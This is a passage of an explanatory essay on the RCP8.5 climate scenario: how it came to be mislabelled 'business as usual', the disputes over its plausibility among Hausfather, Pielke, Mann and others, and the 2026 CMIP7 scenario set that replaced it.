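The Fourth National Climate Assessment was careful to call RCP8.5 "a higher scenario", and warned in its introductory guide that it had not evaluated whether the social assumptions behind the pathways were feasible. It said that annual losses in some sectors could reach hundreds of billions of dollars if emissions were high and adaptation was limited or absent. But the sentence just before that one was about what would happen without "more significant global mitigation efforts", so readers could easily take the two together as a forecast of the cost of inaction.

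VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, began its story by saying that days too hot or smoggy for work "will cost" the economy up to $155 billion a year by 2090, which is the RCP8.5 figure for lost wages. "Up to" hedged the amount, but "will" presented a projection as a forecast. Planetizen's *Climate Report Written by Federal Government Warns of Dire Impact on Economy* repeated a description of the Assessment's figures, including $141 billion for heat-related deaths, as "price tags", which suggests that these amounts will be paid.

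Other publications kept more of the context. The Congressional Research Service's *Projected Economic Impacts of Climate Change*, a briefing for Congress, repeated the "hundreds of billions" but included the condition that emissions keep growing. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *New National Climate Assessment Shows Climate Change is a Threat*, a blog post by an advocacy group, named both pathways. It presented the gap between them, such as 60% less damage to roads and electricity infrastructure, as the difference that limiting emissions could make, which is correct if the world is heading for RCP8.5.

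The mistake can also affect the analysis itself. *Analyzing climate change impacts on health, energy, water resources, and biodiversity sectors*, a study of climate policy in South Korea, treats RCP8.5 as "Business As Usual" and compares it with RCP4.5 to predict the effect of policy. It describes RCP8.5 as what happens if current carbon dioxide emissions continue, although emissions in that pathway triple over the century. Warming is 4.8°C in its baseline and 2.8°C with policy. Hausfather's estimate for the policies already in force in 2025 is only slightly above 2.8°C, so most of the benefit the study attributes to new policy would occur without it.

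### Why Hausfather and Peters objected to the label

In *Emissions*, a 2020 commentary in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters asked researchers to stop using the worst case as the most likely outcome. They worried mainly that RCP8.5 made action look hopeless, which is almost the reverse of the complaint that it frightens people into action. According to Scientific American's *The Worst Climate Scenarios May No Longer Be the Most Likely*, they argued that getting to well below 2°C would take much less extra investment from 3°C than from 5°C. A finance minister who assumes a 5°C baseline may conclude that the Paris Agreement's targets are unaffordable.

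In Hausfather's later figures, emissions between 2024 and 2100 total about 7,600 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in SSP5-8.5, 2,814 billion in the Medium scenario and 673 billion in the Low scenario. Reaching the Low scenario would therefore mean avoiding about 6,900 billion tonnes if the baseline is SSP5-8.5, but only about 2,100 billion, less than a third as much, if the baseline is the Medium scenario.

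Limiting warming to 1.8°C takes the same solar farms and power lines whichever baseline an analyst chooses. The baseline only determines which of them count as a cost of climate policy and which ones companies would have built anyway. Labeling a high-emissions scenario "business as usual" therefore makes new policy look more expensive than it is.

A high baseline exaggerates the benefits of a climate policy as well as its costs, and the two errors partly cancel. In the example above, the benefit of reaching 1.8°C is 3.6 times as large from SSP5-8.5 as from current policy, but there are also about 3.2 times as many tonnes to avoid. If every tonne cost the same, the benefit per dollar would hardly change. In practice the cost per tonne varies, because the cheapest cuts come first and renewables are expensive in RCP8.5. Still, an analyst who uses one high baseline throughout might rank policies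 sensibly while badly overstating their benefits and costs. Mixing baselines is worse. If the benefits come from a study that used RCP8.5 and the costs from one that used current policy, the benefit per dollar will look about three times as large as it is.

Hausfather and Peters also thought the "business as usual" label led to poor planning, since a city that mistakes the worst case for the expected one may spend money on defences when it needs that money elsewhere. They did not ask people to stop using RCP8.5. According to a later critic, the Center for Progressive Reform, they would have accepted the label "unlikely worst case".

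Some climate scientists disliked the commentary. Michael Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, noted that Hausfather had made a similar argument a month earlier for the Breakthrough Institute, the think tank where he then worked. The institute's founder had used it in a newspaper article that Mann considered highly dismissive of the need for rapid emissions cuts. Mann also pointed out that the range usually cited for business as usual, based on IPCC projections, was 3°C to 5°C, whereas Hausfather had argued for about 3°C. Hausfather and Peters worried that a high number would make people give up, while Mann worried about complacency. Either might be right about some readers, but readers' reactions are a poor reason for choosing a baseline.

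Gavin Schmidt, writing on RealClimate, was happy to drop "business as usual" but thought the change "not very substantive". He proposed judging how much the change mattered on a scale that ran from authors editing a sentence or two to rewriting all their papers from scratch. To place a paper on that scale, one has to know which of its results depend on the emissions scenario.

### Damage per degree

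Three degrees of warming does much the same damage whichever scenario led to it, so researchers can discard a scenario and still use the relationship between warming and damage. Sarofim and colleagues, from the EPA and a consulting firm, took this approach for nine US sectors. They used simulations from six climate models to estimate the damage at each whole degree of national warming from 0 to 6°C, regardless of when it occurred.

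Sarofim and colleagues' results for winter recreation show the advantage of plotting losses by temperature instead of by year. The losses from the six models spread widely when plotted by year, because some models warm faster than others, but they fall almost on a line when plotted by temperature, with a standard error below 2% of the line's slope. Sarofim and colleagues expected that adding RCP4.5 would spread out the graph by year even more and leave the temperature graph nearly unchanged.

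The FrEDI model, described in *Advancing the estimation of future climate impacts within the United States*, uses such relationships to estimate damage in 20 sectors for new emissions scenarios within seconds. The IPCC's sixth assessment similarly showed the economic benefit of getting below 2°C from starting points of 4°C, 3°C and just above 2°C, so readers can choose the starting point they find most plausible.

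Some weaknesses of per-degree results also involve a baseline. Hsiang and colleagues' average of 1.2% of GDP per degree comes from a sample that includes the very hot RCP8.5 simulations. On their curve, one more degree of warming costs about 0.6% of GDP at 1°C and 1.7% at 5°C. Multiplying the average by the 2.3°C of further warming in the Medium scenario gives 2.8%, twice the 1.4% from the curve.

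Dollar estimates of harm are harder to separate from a scenario than temperatures are. Using the population and economy of 2010, Sarofim and colleagues estimated labour losses of $8 billion a year per degree of national warming. At that rate, even 6°C of warming would cost less than $50 billion a year, compared with the Assessment's $155 billion for 2090. Most of the difference presumably comes from more workers earning higher wages by 2090. In some sectors, assumptions about adaptation also changed the estimated damage by as much as a factor of ten.

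Other damage depends on how the world got to a given temperature. Sea level responds to heat that has built up over decades, so it would differ depending on whether the world reached 3°C in 2060 or in 2110. Sarofim and colleagues' method doesn't capture damage that depends on the speed of warming. Carbon dioxide also has direct effects, such as ocean acidification. Hsiang and colleagues found that crop yields fall by 9.1% per degree if the extra carbon dioxide helps plants grow, and by 12.1% if it doesn't.

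Damage per degree also doesn't show when the damage will arrive. In Hausfather's runs, the world crosses 3°C in the 2080s in the High scenario and around 2110 in the Medium one. People in a farming region can use the extra 25 or 30 years to breed new crops or shift to other work.

The studies above would fall at different points on Schmidt's scale. Hsiang and colleagues could keep their damage function, change a phrase in the abstract and recalculate the county results for a lower pathway. The Assessment already contained figures for RCP4.5, so journalists could have led with $80 billion as easily as $155 billion. The South Korean study would need a new policy test, since its baseline is too hot and its policy case is close to the path the world was already on. Critics are therefore right that RCP8.5 inflated totals for a particular date and the supposed benefits of policy, but their criticism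 applies much less to research on the effects of a given amount of warming.

### Planning for a particular place

The Center for Progressive Reform's *RCP 8.5 Is Fine, Actually* defends the scenario for a different purpose, studying local extremes. An engineer designing a bridge needs to know the worst flood at one bend of one river, and global averages are little help. Global climate models divide the world into large blocks, so researchers have to "downscale" the results, adding local detail with a second method. They don't have the computing power to downscale every combination of scenario and model. The Center argues that they should prioritize hot runs, because these can show local extremes that might also occur with lower emissions.

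The case for hot runs is stronger when they are used with the per-degree method. A simulation that reaches 5°C passes through 2°C and 3°C on the way, so one computationally intensive run provides data for several levels of warming. A run that stops at 3°C provides no data on 5°C. Scientific American quoted Robert Kopp, who worked on the county study with Hsiang, calling RCP8.5 "very useful" for learning how models simulate a 5°C world. Few climate models run past 2100, but a world still emitting then could reach such temperatures later. Hausfather gives the Medium scenario a one-in-four chance of passing 4°C by 2150.

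The Center also argues that lower emissions could bring the warming people associate with RCP8.5, if the climate is more sensitive than expected or if warming wetlands release more methane. It overstates its case by claiming that the pathways include only fossil fuel emissions. Their designers also required data on other gases and land use. The risk is real, but Hausfather puts the chance that the Medium scenario reaches 4°C by 2100 at about 3%. That risk justifies testing how a bridge would hold up in a much hotter climate, but not assuming that the bridge will face one.

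The Center calls RCP8.5 "the ultimate stress test", since a plan that survives it should cope with milder conditions. A stress test shows where a design fails, but planners still have to decide what the extra strength is worth. If a town is already digging up a street, a wider storm drain may cost little more than a narrow one, so it makes sense to size the drain for a very unlikely storm. Before paying to move the whole town uphill, however, the council would want to know how likely the flood is, and RCP8.5 has no assigned probability.

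## The evidence for and against RCP8.5 as a plausible future

RCP8.5's designers gave it no probability, so other researchers have tried to estimate one. Their estimates run from a few in ten thousand to 35%, partly because the researchers test different things. RCP8.5 can mean a path of emissions, the forcing those emissions produce, or the four or five degrees of warming people associate with it. The world could warm that much without those emissions. Critics have mostly tested the emissions, and defenders have mostly argued from the forcing and the warming.

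### Whether there is enough coal

Coal use rises almost tenfold over the century in RCP8.5, so the scenario's plausibility depends partly on whether that much coal could be mined. For decades energy modellers treated coal as a "backstop", a fuel plentiful enough to take over whenever oil and gas ran short. They relied on the reserve-to-production ratio, which is known reserves divided by one year's output, and which older surveys put at more than 300 years. In *The 1000 GtC coal question*, Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2017) asked whether modellers could still count on so much coal.

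In a working-paper version from 2016, Ritchie and Dowlatabadi tracked the reserve figures of the World Energy Council and Germany's federal geological institute from 1989 to 2014. Burning all the reserves reported in the late 1980s would have released more than 1,200 billion tonnes of carbon. In modern assessments the figure is below 400 billion, and the ratio of reserves to annual production has fallen to less than 100 years. At 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of carbon, the remaining reserves would yield at most about 1,470 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, a fifth of the century's emissions in RCP8.5. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi found that no-policy scenarios commonly include burning many times the known reserves by 2100.

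Coal prices and output roughly doubled over the period. Economists would expect higher prices to increase reserves, because companies can then afford to mine poorer deposits, but reserves fell by about 15% after 2000. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi think the old figures were bad. Surveyors had counted some deposits twice and carried over Soviet definitions that included coal whether or not anyone could recover it. As mining expanded, companies learned which seams were too deep, too steep or too broken up to mine. They also bought bigger machines, which dig faster but can't work every deposit.

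Coal use could still exceed reserves, which are only the coal that companies could mine at a profit. The total in the ground is far larger, and some modellers defended their scenarios on this basis. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi answer that extracting the rest would require something like underground gasification, in which operators burn the coal in place and pipe up the gas. They think this is unlikely to be used commercially. Somebody would also have to buy the coal, probably as liquid fuel to replace oil.

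The coal test is therefore a good argument against calling RCP8.5 business as usual, but it doesn't show that the scenario is impossible. Countries determined to burn that much coal might find a way to mine it, though it is harder to explain why they would want to when solar power is getting cheaper every year.

### Emissions and incomes since 2005

*IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth* (Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues, 2020) compares the growth rates in no-policy scenarios for 2005–2020 with actual growth from 2005 to 2017. The scenarios came from the IPCC's fifth assessment and from a newer set built on the SSP storylines. Carbon dioxide emissions from energy had grown more slowly than in 83% of the older scenarios and 73% of the newer ones.

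To find out why, Burgess and colleagues split emissions into the four factors of the Kaya identity. Population was about as projected, and so was global energy use per dollar of income. Most of the error came from income per person, which grew more slowly than projected in every region in the newer scenarios and everywhere but Asia in most of the older ones. The recession of 2008–2009 accounts for nearly all of the error in rich countries and a good part of it in the former Soviet Union, but little of it elsewhere. In the Middle East, Africa and Latin America, the timing of the errors better fits other events, such as the Syrian civil war and Venezuela's inflation crisis.

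Incomes might still catch up. Burgess and colleagues calculated how fast they would have to grow:

Growth needed = growth in the scenario + past error × (15 ÷ years remaining)

The past error is how many percentage points a year too high the scenario's income growth was over its first 15 years. If it was one point too high, incomes would have to grow 0.75 points a year faster than the scenario assumes to catch up between 2020 and 2040, but only about 0.19 points faster to catch up by 2100. Burgess and colleagues consider catching up by 2040 unlikely, but think it possible by 2100 if growth is strong.

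The finding about incomes is no reason to reject RCP8.5, which describes a relatively poor world. Its income per person rises to about two and a half times the starting level over the century, or roughly 0.9% a year, and even the low end of economists' projections for the world, which run from about 1% to 3% a year, is slightly faster. Slow growth is a much better reason to doubt SSP5-8.5, which reaches the same forcing through growth that makes nearly everyone rich.

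The coal use assumed in RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 makes both scenarios less plausible. Burgess and colleagues compared them with projections from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy. Under current policies, the IEA expected coal use per person to fall up to 2040, while both scenarios have it growing severalfold by 2100. The IEA's projections, and similar ones from oil companies and the US government, put energy emissions by 2040 below the entire range of no-policy scenarios. The scenarios had also assumed that solar power would stay much more expensive relative to coal than it did.

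A defender of RCP8.5 could reply that this test is unfair, because the scenario describes a world without climate policy and the real world has had some. If subsidies made solar panels cheap, their low price doesn't prove that they would have been cheap without subsidies. That's a fair point about RCP8.5 as a picture of what would have happened without policy. But most people who called it business as usual meant the future we are heading for, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether policy or luck made the panels cheap. Van Vuuren told Hausfather in 2019 that RCP8.5 had probably become less likely since it came out, for both reasons.

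### Five per cent or thirty-five

In the same 2019 article, Hausfather reported two estimates of how likely RCP8.5 was. In an expert elicitation, a structured survey of specialists' probability estimates, energy experts gave it a 5% chance among all possible futures without climate policy. A study co-authored by the Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus estimated a 35% chance that the world would exceed RCP8.5 by the end of the century.

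The 5% figure is for a world in which governments do nothing about the climate. Allowing for climate policy would lower it, so the disagreement is larger than it looks.

The two groups of experts had been thinking about different things. Nordhaus and his co-authors surveyed macroeconomists about long-run growth, and their answers varied widely. Over 80 years, income per person rises to 2.2 times its starting level if it grows by 1% a year, and to 10.6 times if it grows by 3%. If carbon dioxide emissions per dollar of income are the same in both cases, emissions are almost five times as high in the second. Uncertainty about growth then makes very high emissions look quite likely.

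Energy experts are more likely to question whether anyone would burn that much coal. A rich, fast-growing world would probably also have better technology and more money to spend on clean air. If its carbon dioxide emissions per dollar fell by an extra 1% a year, it would emit only about twice as much as the slow-growing world. Burgess and colleagues also doubt that emissions would keep up with incomes. They accept that incomes could overtake even the highest scenarios by 2100, but think the carbon per unit of energy in those scenarios would still be implausible.

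Counting scenarios can't settle whether RCP8.5 is plausible either. RCP8.5 was originally near the top of the range of no-policy scenarios, but by the IPCC's fifth assessment, the middle of the IPCC's collection of such scenarios was closer to RCP8.5 than to any of the other three pathways. The middle moved because different modellers had submitted different scenarios, not because a coal-heavy future had become more likely.

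A more recent estimate treats emissions and forcing separately. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* (Sarofim, Smith and colleagues, 2024) starts with 10,000 emissions paths that the research institute Resources for the Future built from experts' views on population, economic growth and carbon per dollar. The experts had allowed for future climate policy. The paper runs each path through 1,001 versions of a simple climate model, each consistent with past temperatures, and counts how many of the ten million results pass each level of forcing.

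| Forcing exceeded (watts per square metre) | In 2100 | In 2150 | In 2300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 0.5% | 7% | 20% |
| 7.0 | 7% | 22% | 32% |
| 6.0 | 25% | 37% | 43% |
| 4.5 | 68% | 65% | 62% |

The chance of exceeding the carbon dioxide emissions of SSP5-8.5 in 2100 was 0.03%. The chance of exceeding its forcing level was about 18 times higher, because forests, soils and oceans may absorb less carbon than expected, or methane may build up faster. The same data can therefore give very different estimates of the scenario's plausibility, depending on whether researchers compare emissions or forcing.

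These small numbers are fragile, since 0.03% of 10,000 emissions paths is only three paths. Sarofim and colleagues say the extremes should be treated with some scepticism. They compared their paths with those from a statistical method based on past trends and found very similar emissions at the 95th percentile, but a median almost twice as high. Srikrishnan, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic projections of baseline twenty-first century CO2 emissions*, say there is no consensus on how likely different levels of future emissions are.

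According to Sarofim and colleagues, the estimated chance of passing 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100 fell from double digits to below 1% in about 14 years, mostly because expected emissions came down. In its sixth assessment, the IPCC also considered the likelihood of such high-emissions scenarios low. The difference between estimates of 0.5% and 2% deserves little weight, but an estimate of 35% would now be very hard to defend.

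### The argument over cumulative emissions

In 2020 Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy published a defence of RCP8.5 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They added up the carbon dioxide people had emitted since 2005 and found the total within 1% of RCP8.5. *“Worst case” CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*, an announcement from Schwalm and Duffy's research centre, Woodwell Climate, said that RCP8.5 was also the best match for emissions up to mid-century under current and stated policies.

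Hausfather and Peters replied in the same journal that two lower scenarios, SSP2-4.5 and SSP4-6.0, fit better.

Schwalm's emissions total is within 1% of RCP8.5, but Burgess and colleagues found emissions near the bottom of the range of no-policy scenarios. One reason for the difference is that Burgess and colleagues looked at carbon dioxide from energy, while Schwalm's total also includes emissions from land use, such as clearing forests. Another is that differences in annual emissions show up slowly in a running total. If one path keeps emissions constant and a second raises them by 2% a year, annual emissions are 35% apart after 15 years, but the totals differ by only 15%. After 80 years, the second total is 2.4 times the first. A close match over the first 15 years is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the century, and it does little to distinguish RCP8.5 from lower pathways that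 started from about the same place.

The match up to 2050 also depends on high figures for land-use emissions. The IEA projects emissions from energy but not from land use, so Schwalm and his co-authors had to add their own figures for land. Burgess and colleagues point out that these were substantially higher than in any of the SSP scenarios. The extra carbon from land made up for fossil fuel emissions that fell short of RCP8.5, so the match disappears with land-use figures from the usual range.

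In Schwalm's favour, carbon from a burning forest warms the planet as much as carbon from a power station, so it makes sense to compare total emissions. The choice of scenario also matters less before 2050. Sarofim and colleagues found that for the first few decades, uncertainty about how the climate system responds affects forcing more than uncertainty about emissions does, because the emissions paths haven't had time to separate. Someone assessing flood risk for a 30-year mortgage can therefore use RCP8.5 without much error.

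But the same person could use SSP2-4.5 without much error, so this is no reason to prefer RCP8.5. A match up to 2020, or even 2050, also doesn't support using RCP8.5 for 2100, because the scenario's enormous growth in coal use has to continue through the second half of the century. Schwalm and his co-authors were right about total emissions so far, but that total doesn't show how emissions will change, so Hausfather and Peters had the better argument.

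### High warming from lower emissions

Another defence of RCP8.5 concedes that its coal use is implausible but holds that its warming is still possible. Mann's 2020 response to Hausfather and Peters mostly takes this line. Mann cited a 2016 study that projected about 3.2°C of warming under current policies, with as much as a 17% chance of more than 4.1°C. He thought even this was too low, because such projections left out carbon-cycle feedbacks, in which warming itself releases more carbon dioxide or methane. He wrote that Australia's bushfires that summer had released roughly twice as much carbon as the country's fossil fuels had in a year. The newest climate models also seemed to project more warming than the previous generation. For these reasons, Mann found it "very difficult to rule out" more than 4°C.

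Hausfather describes an experiment on how much feedbacks could add to the forcing in RCP8.5. Researchers gave climate models the scenario's emissions, rather than the usual preset concentrations, and had the models calculate how much carbon dioxide stayed in the air. On average, carbon dioxide was 44 parts per million higher, which raised the forcing from 8.5 to about 8.75 watts per square metre. The middle estimate of Sarofim and colleagues for 2100 is 5.1, so an average feedback of 0.25 would close less than a tenth of the gap to 8.5. Reaching 8.5 would require a much stronger feedback than average, and probably high emissions as well.

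High climate sensitivity is the more likely route to a very hot world. In the runs by Sarofim and colleagues, which include carbon-cycle and methane feedbacks, the middle estimate of warming in 2100 is 2.8°C, and one run in twenty exceeds 4.2°C. The simple model leaves out thawing permafrost, so the true chance of such warming may be somewhat higher. Mann was right that nobody can rule out 4°C, but a chance of about one in twenty is well below the 17% he quoted, which he expected newer research to raise. The comparison isn't exact, since the 2016 study held policy fixed and the later one let it change.

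Van Vuuren gave Hausfather much the same defence in 2019. He thought a forcing of around 8.5 was "not implausible" because strong feedbacks, such as methane from the tundra, could help produce it. He also thought a sensitive climate could bring similar warming from a lower forcing. He wanted researchers to keep a high-end scenario and label it as high-end.

Pielke answers this kind of defence by saying that one error doesn't excuse another. If a climate model leaves out permafrost, researchers can add permafrost or run the model at a higher sensitivity. Adding coal instead may produce about the right temperature, but it makes the simulated oceans too acidic for that temperature, and anyone who uses the scenario to price climate policy will credit governments with preventing emissions that nobody was going to produce. It also hides where the danger comes from. A town council should know whether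 its worst case depends on a return to coal, which it can watch for, or on more warming than expected from a given level of emissions, which it may not be able to see coming.

In *BAU wow wow*, Schmidt (2020) argued that the bigger question was which range of emissions to explore, and that scientists need to revisit it every few years as knowledge improves. Four years later, Sarofim and colleagues asked the designers of the next scenarios to keep one that reaches 8.5 watts per square metre of forcing by 2100. They didn't expect the world to reach that level by then, but argued that such a scenario can show the effects of reaching it later. The designers set their new maximum lower.

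### Whether an unlikely worst case should guide decisions

Planners need to decide how unlikely a future must be before they can ignore it. Sarofim and colleagues mention advice that nuclear plants should keep the risk of a large release of radioactivity to one in a million a year, and observe that few people carry an umbrella for less than a 10% chance of rain. They choose 1% for a high-end climate scenario, but acknowledge that others might choose differently. By that standard, a forcing of 8.5 is worth considering for 2150 but not for 2100. For decisions about adaptation they suggest a forcing of 6, which has a 25% chance, because planning for 8.5 could mean building sea walls higher than necessary or abandoning homes that would have been safe.

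*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argued that scientists pay too little attention to extreme climate change. Luke Kemp, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and his colleagues wanted research on whether climate change could cause the collapse of societies worldwide or even human extinction. They defined extreme climate change as warming of 3°C or more by 2100, and estimated that the world was on course for 2.1°C to 3.9°C.

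Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that such research was worth doing but denied that it was neglected, since RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 made up about half of the mentions of scenarios in the IPCC's last two reports on climate impacts. They considered SSP2-4.5 a more plausible high-end scenario. It leads to 2.1°C to 3.5°C of warming, for which they cited damage of about 2% to 15% of world GDP in 2100. Even under the storyline with the slowest growth, income per person would more than double in most countries.

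They also warned that frightening forecasts can do harm, citing China's one-child policy, which fears of overpopulation had helped to bring about. In an international survey of young people, 45% said that thoughts about climate change affected their daily lives. The survey doesn't show that RCP8.5 caused this, because young people might worry just as much about 3°C of warming.

Kemp and colleagues, in *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), objected that counting scenarios is a poor measure of how much people study catastrophe. They have a point, since researchers can run a crop model under RCP8.5 and report a 20% lower yield without studying what governments or armies would do in a famine. Climate research could easily overuse RCP8.5 and still neglect collapse. Kemp and colleagues also cited text-mining studies that found high levels of warming were under-studied relative to their likelihood.

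In *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, Pielke called the warming range of 2.1°C to 3.9°C out of date because it relied on emissions data that stopped in 2015. He preferred a newer estimate with an upper end of 2.9°C. But Hausfather's 2026 runs for the Medium scenario, which freezes current policy, gave 2.2°C to 3.9°C, almost the same as the range Pielke rejected. Lower emissions don't rule out high warming, because the climate may be very sensitive to greenhouse gases.

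The other dispute concerns a chain of five risks, each with a 1% chance. By Pielke's account, Kemp and colleagues added these up to get a 5% chance of catastrophe, when they should have multiplied them to get one in ten billion. Adding is roughly right if any one of the five would be enough to cause the catastrophe, and multiplying is right if all five must happen and none makes another more likely. In a cascade, one disaster raises the chance of the next, so neither method works. If a crop failure has a 1% chance, and each of the four later steps has a 50% chance once the one before it has happened, the chance of all five is one in 1,600. That is far below 5%, but more than six million times Pielke's figure. The result depends on how strongly the disasters are connected, which is a good reason to do the research that Kemp and colleagues asked for.

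If a forcing above 8.5 in 2100 had a 0.5% chance of happening and would destroy the entire world economy for that year, the expected loss would be 0.5% of GDP. The damage that Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie cite for a much more likely future is 4 to 30 times as large. For most purposes, then, the middle of the range should count for more than the extreme. The exception is a permanent loss such as extinction, which would extend to every later year. Anyone who thinks 4°C or 5°C could cause such a loss has a reason to care about very small probabilities. Otherwise, it makes sense to plan mostly for about 3°C.

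The dispute resumed in September 2026, after the designers had dropped RCP8.5. Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells wrote in the *New York Times* that high-end warming "remains very much on the table". They cited Hausfather's estimate of a one-in-four chance of passing 4°C by 2150 under current policies. In a separate post, Hausfather put the chance at about 70% if governments reversed their policies and actively supported fossil fuels. Andrew Dessler, who writes for the same climate newsletter as Hausfather, agreed with them in *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table*.

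Pielke (2026), in *Fool Us Once*, called this a "Trojan Horse" for bringing RCP8.5 back. The energy models behind the new scenarios stop in 2100. The designers extended the emissions curves beyond that date so that climate scientists could study slow processes such as melting ice, and they said these extensions didn't come from any model of the economy. In the High scenario, emissions are still rising in 2150, by which time the world has emitted about as much carbon dioxide as it does by 2100 in RCP8.5. Pielke also objected to the word "forecasts" in the article, since the figures came from Hausfather's own runs and are valid only if the scenario comes true.

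Pielke is right about the word and about the extensions. A one-in-four chance "under current policies" assumes that governments leave their policies unchanged for 125 years, which nobody expects. But the result isn't equivalent to RCP8.5, at least for the Medium scenario. By Pielke's figure, that scenario's extension adds about 1,300 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2100 and 2150. This brings total emissions since 2024 to about 4,100 billion tonnes, a little over half of the SSP5-8.5 total by 2100. The runs that pass 4°C do so mainly because their climate sensitivity is high.

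Other evidence about 2150 doesn't depend on the extensions. Sarofim and colleagues used emissions paths based on expert judgments that reach as far as 2300 and allow for new climate policy. On those paths, the chance of passing 8.5 watts per square metre by 2150 was still about 7%. Guesses about the economy of 2150 deserve little confidence, and Sarofim and colleagues say much the same. But 7% is too high to ignore in deciding how quickly to stop emitting carbon dioxide, because much of what people emit this century will still be in the air in 2150. The risk matters much less when designing a bridge that will need replacing in 2090.

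## How climate modellers dropped the no-policy baseline in 2026

In 2022 the IPCC told researchers not to present scenarios like RCP8.5 as business as usual, though it acknowledged that such scenarios are "very useful to explore high-end risks". The sentence appears in the IPCC chapter *Mitigation Pathways Compatible with Long-term Goals*, and Climate Matters, a University of Hamburg blog, quotes it in full. Riahi, Peters and van Vuuren, who helped write the chapter, had all already tried to correct the label elsewhere.

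The chapter's longer discussion is more tentative. Its IPCC authors judged that high-end scenarios had become much less likely since the previous assessment, but they didn't rule them out, because emissions in developing countries were still tracking RCP8.5 and high land-use emissions could keep the world total close to it. They reported that most scenarios without additional climate policy had at least an even chance of staying below 4°C in 2100. They also noted that modellers were increasingly building existing policies into their reference scenarios. The no-policy baseline was therefore already going out of use before anyone formally dropped it.

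### What the designers meant by "implausible"

A group of researchers called ScenarioMIP chooses the emissions scenarios that climate modelling centres around the world run in common. The IPCC assesses scenarios but doesn't design them. ScenarioMIP is part of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, now in its seventh phase (CMIP7). The group met in Reading, England, in June 2023, sent drafts to about 80 advisers, held two further rounds of open review and published its design in April 2026.

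Van Vuuren and colleagues wrote that the high emission levels of the previous scenario set, which they identified with SSP5-8.5, "have become implausible". In half a sentence, they attributed this to cheap renewables, climate policy and recent emissions. They cited the 2020 commentary by Hausfather and Peters and ran no new test. By 2026 this was hardly controversial among people who build scenarios, and the designers treated it as settled.

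Van Vuuren and colleagues define "plausible" loosely, as having a "non-negligible" likelihood, and deliberately set no number for it. They call a scenario implausible if it is too unlikely to be relevant to the purposes of their exercise. They suggest asking whether some chain of causes could lead to the outcome, given what scientists know about nature and society. For scenarios with strong climate policy, they also ask whether people could carry out the emissions cuts, considering technology, cost, institutions and public attitudes.

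On this definition, plausibility depends partly on what a scenario is for. Climate modelling centres have enough computing time for only a few runs, so including a very unlikely future means leaving out a likelier one. Someone designing a dam has no such limit and could reasonably worry about a future too unlikely to include in those runs. "Implausible" is therefore a good deal weaker than "impossible". The definition sets no probability threshold, so nobody can check it against a figure such as the 0.03% chance that Sarofim and colleagues gave the emissions of SSP5-8.5, although it's hard to imagine a threshold for general use that would count 0.03% as plausible.

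The designers give no probabilities because the available methods rest on subjective judgements that researchers don't widely share. They admit that plausibility is a subjective judgement too, but it is an easier one. Dozens of co-authors can agree to drop SSP5-8.5 without agreeing whether its chance is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. The designers leave estimating probabilities to other researchers and encourage them to try several approaches.

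The designers judged plausibility generously at both ends of the range. The new High scenario assumes the burning of considerably more fossil fuel than the world's known reserves. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi raised the same objection to older scenarios, and the designers reply, as earlier modellers did, that the total in the ground is larger. One of the low scenarios relies on burying captured carbon dioxide. According to Hausfather, it would put about 1,750 billion tonnes underground by 2150, more than the prudent limit of 1,460 billion tonnes given in one recent study.

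### The seven scenarios

The designers named the new scenarios after their emissions, so readers no longer have to decode labels like "SSP5-8.5". The table gives Hausfather's figures from September 2026, when the final emissions data came out, and includes two older scenarios for comparison.

| Scenario | What happens | CO₂ emitted 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 (°C, with 5–95% range) |
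|---|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy | 3,820 | 3.3 (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | Like High until mid-century, then net-zero CO₂ by 2100 | 2,566 | 2.8 (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9 (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | Like Medium until 2040, then net-zero CO₂ by 2100 | 1,757 | 2.3 (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Warming likely stays below 2°C | 673 | 1.8 (1.3–2.7) |
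| Low-to-Negative | Late cuts, then large-scale carbon removal | 384 | 1.7 (1.2–2.5) |
| Very Low | The fastest cuts the designers find plausible | 310 | 1.6 (1.1–2.5) |
| SSP3-7.0 (older) | No climate policy, in a poor and divided world | 5,140 | 3.7 |
| SSP5-8.5 (older) | No climate policy, in a rich world run on fossil fuels | 7,600 | 4.7 (3.5–6.2) |

The range for SSP5-8.5 comes from a second comparison, in which Hausfather got a middle value of 4.6°C. All of these figures come from a simple climate model. Modelling centres have started running the scenarios through full climate models, which may give somewhat different results.

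In the High scenario, total carbon dioxide emissions over the rest of the century are half those in SSP5-8.5, and yearly emissions in 2100 are 55 billion tonnes, compared with 126 billion. The highest scenarios in the three previous generations all led to between 4.6°C and 4.9°C of warming in 2100, so this is the first time the top of the range has come down. Warming under High could still exceed 4°C by 2100 if the climate turns out to be highly sensitive to greenhouse gases, according to *Scenarios for CMIP7*, a summary by IAMC, the consortium of modelling teams.

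The bottom of the range moved up because the old SSP1-1.9 scenario had emissions falling rapidly from 2020, which didn't happen. Its replacement, Very Low, has almost three times the emissions from 2024 onwards, and warming reaches about 1.8°C in mid-century before temperatures fall again. The designers now consider some overshoot of the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C goal unavoidable.

In the High-to-Low scenario, governments spend decades undoing climate policy, but emissions then fall so steeply that their total is lower than in the Medium scenario. High-to-Low therefore ends the century slightly cooler.

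Owners would have to scrap boilers installed in the 2040s long before they wore out. The designers set this scenario in a rich world with advanced technology and strong international institutions, which might manage such a turnaround.

### Why the set starts from current policy

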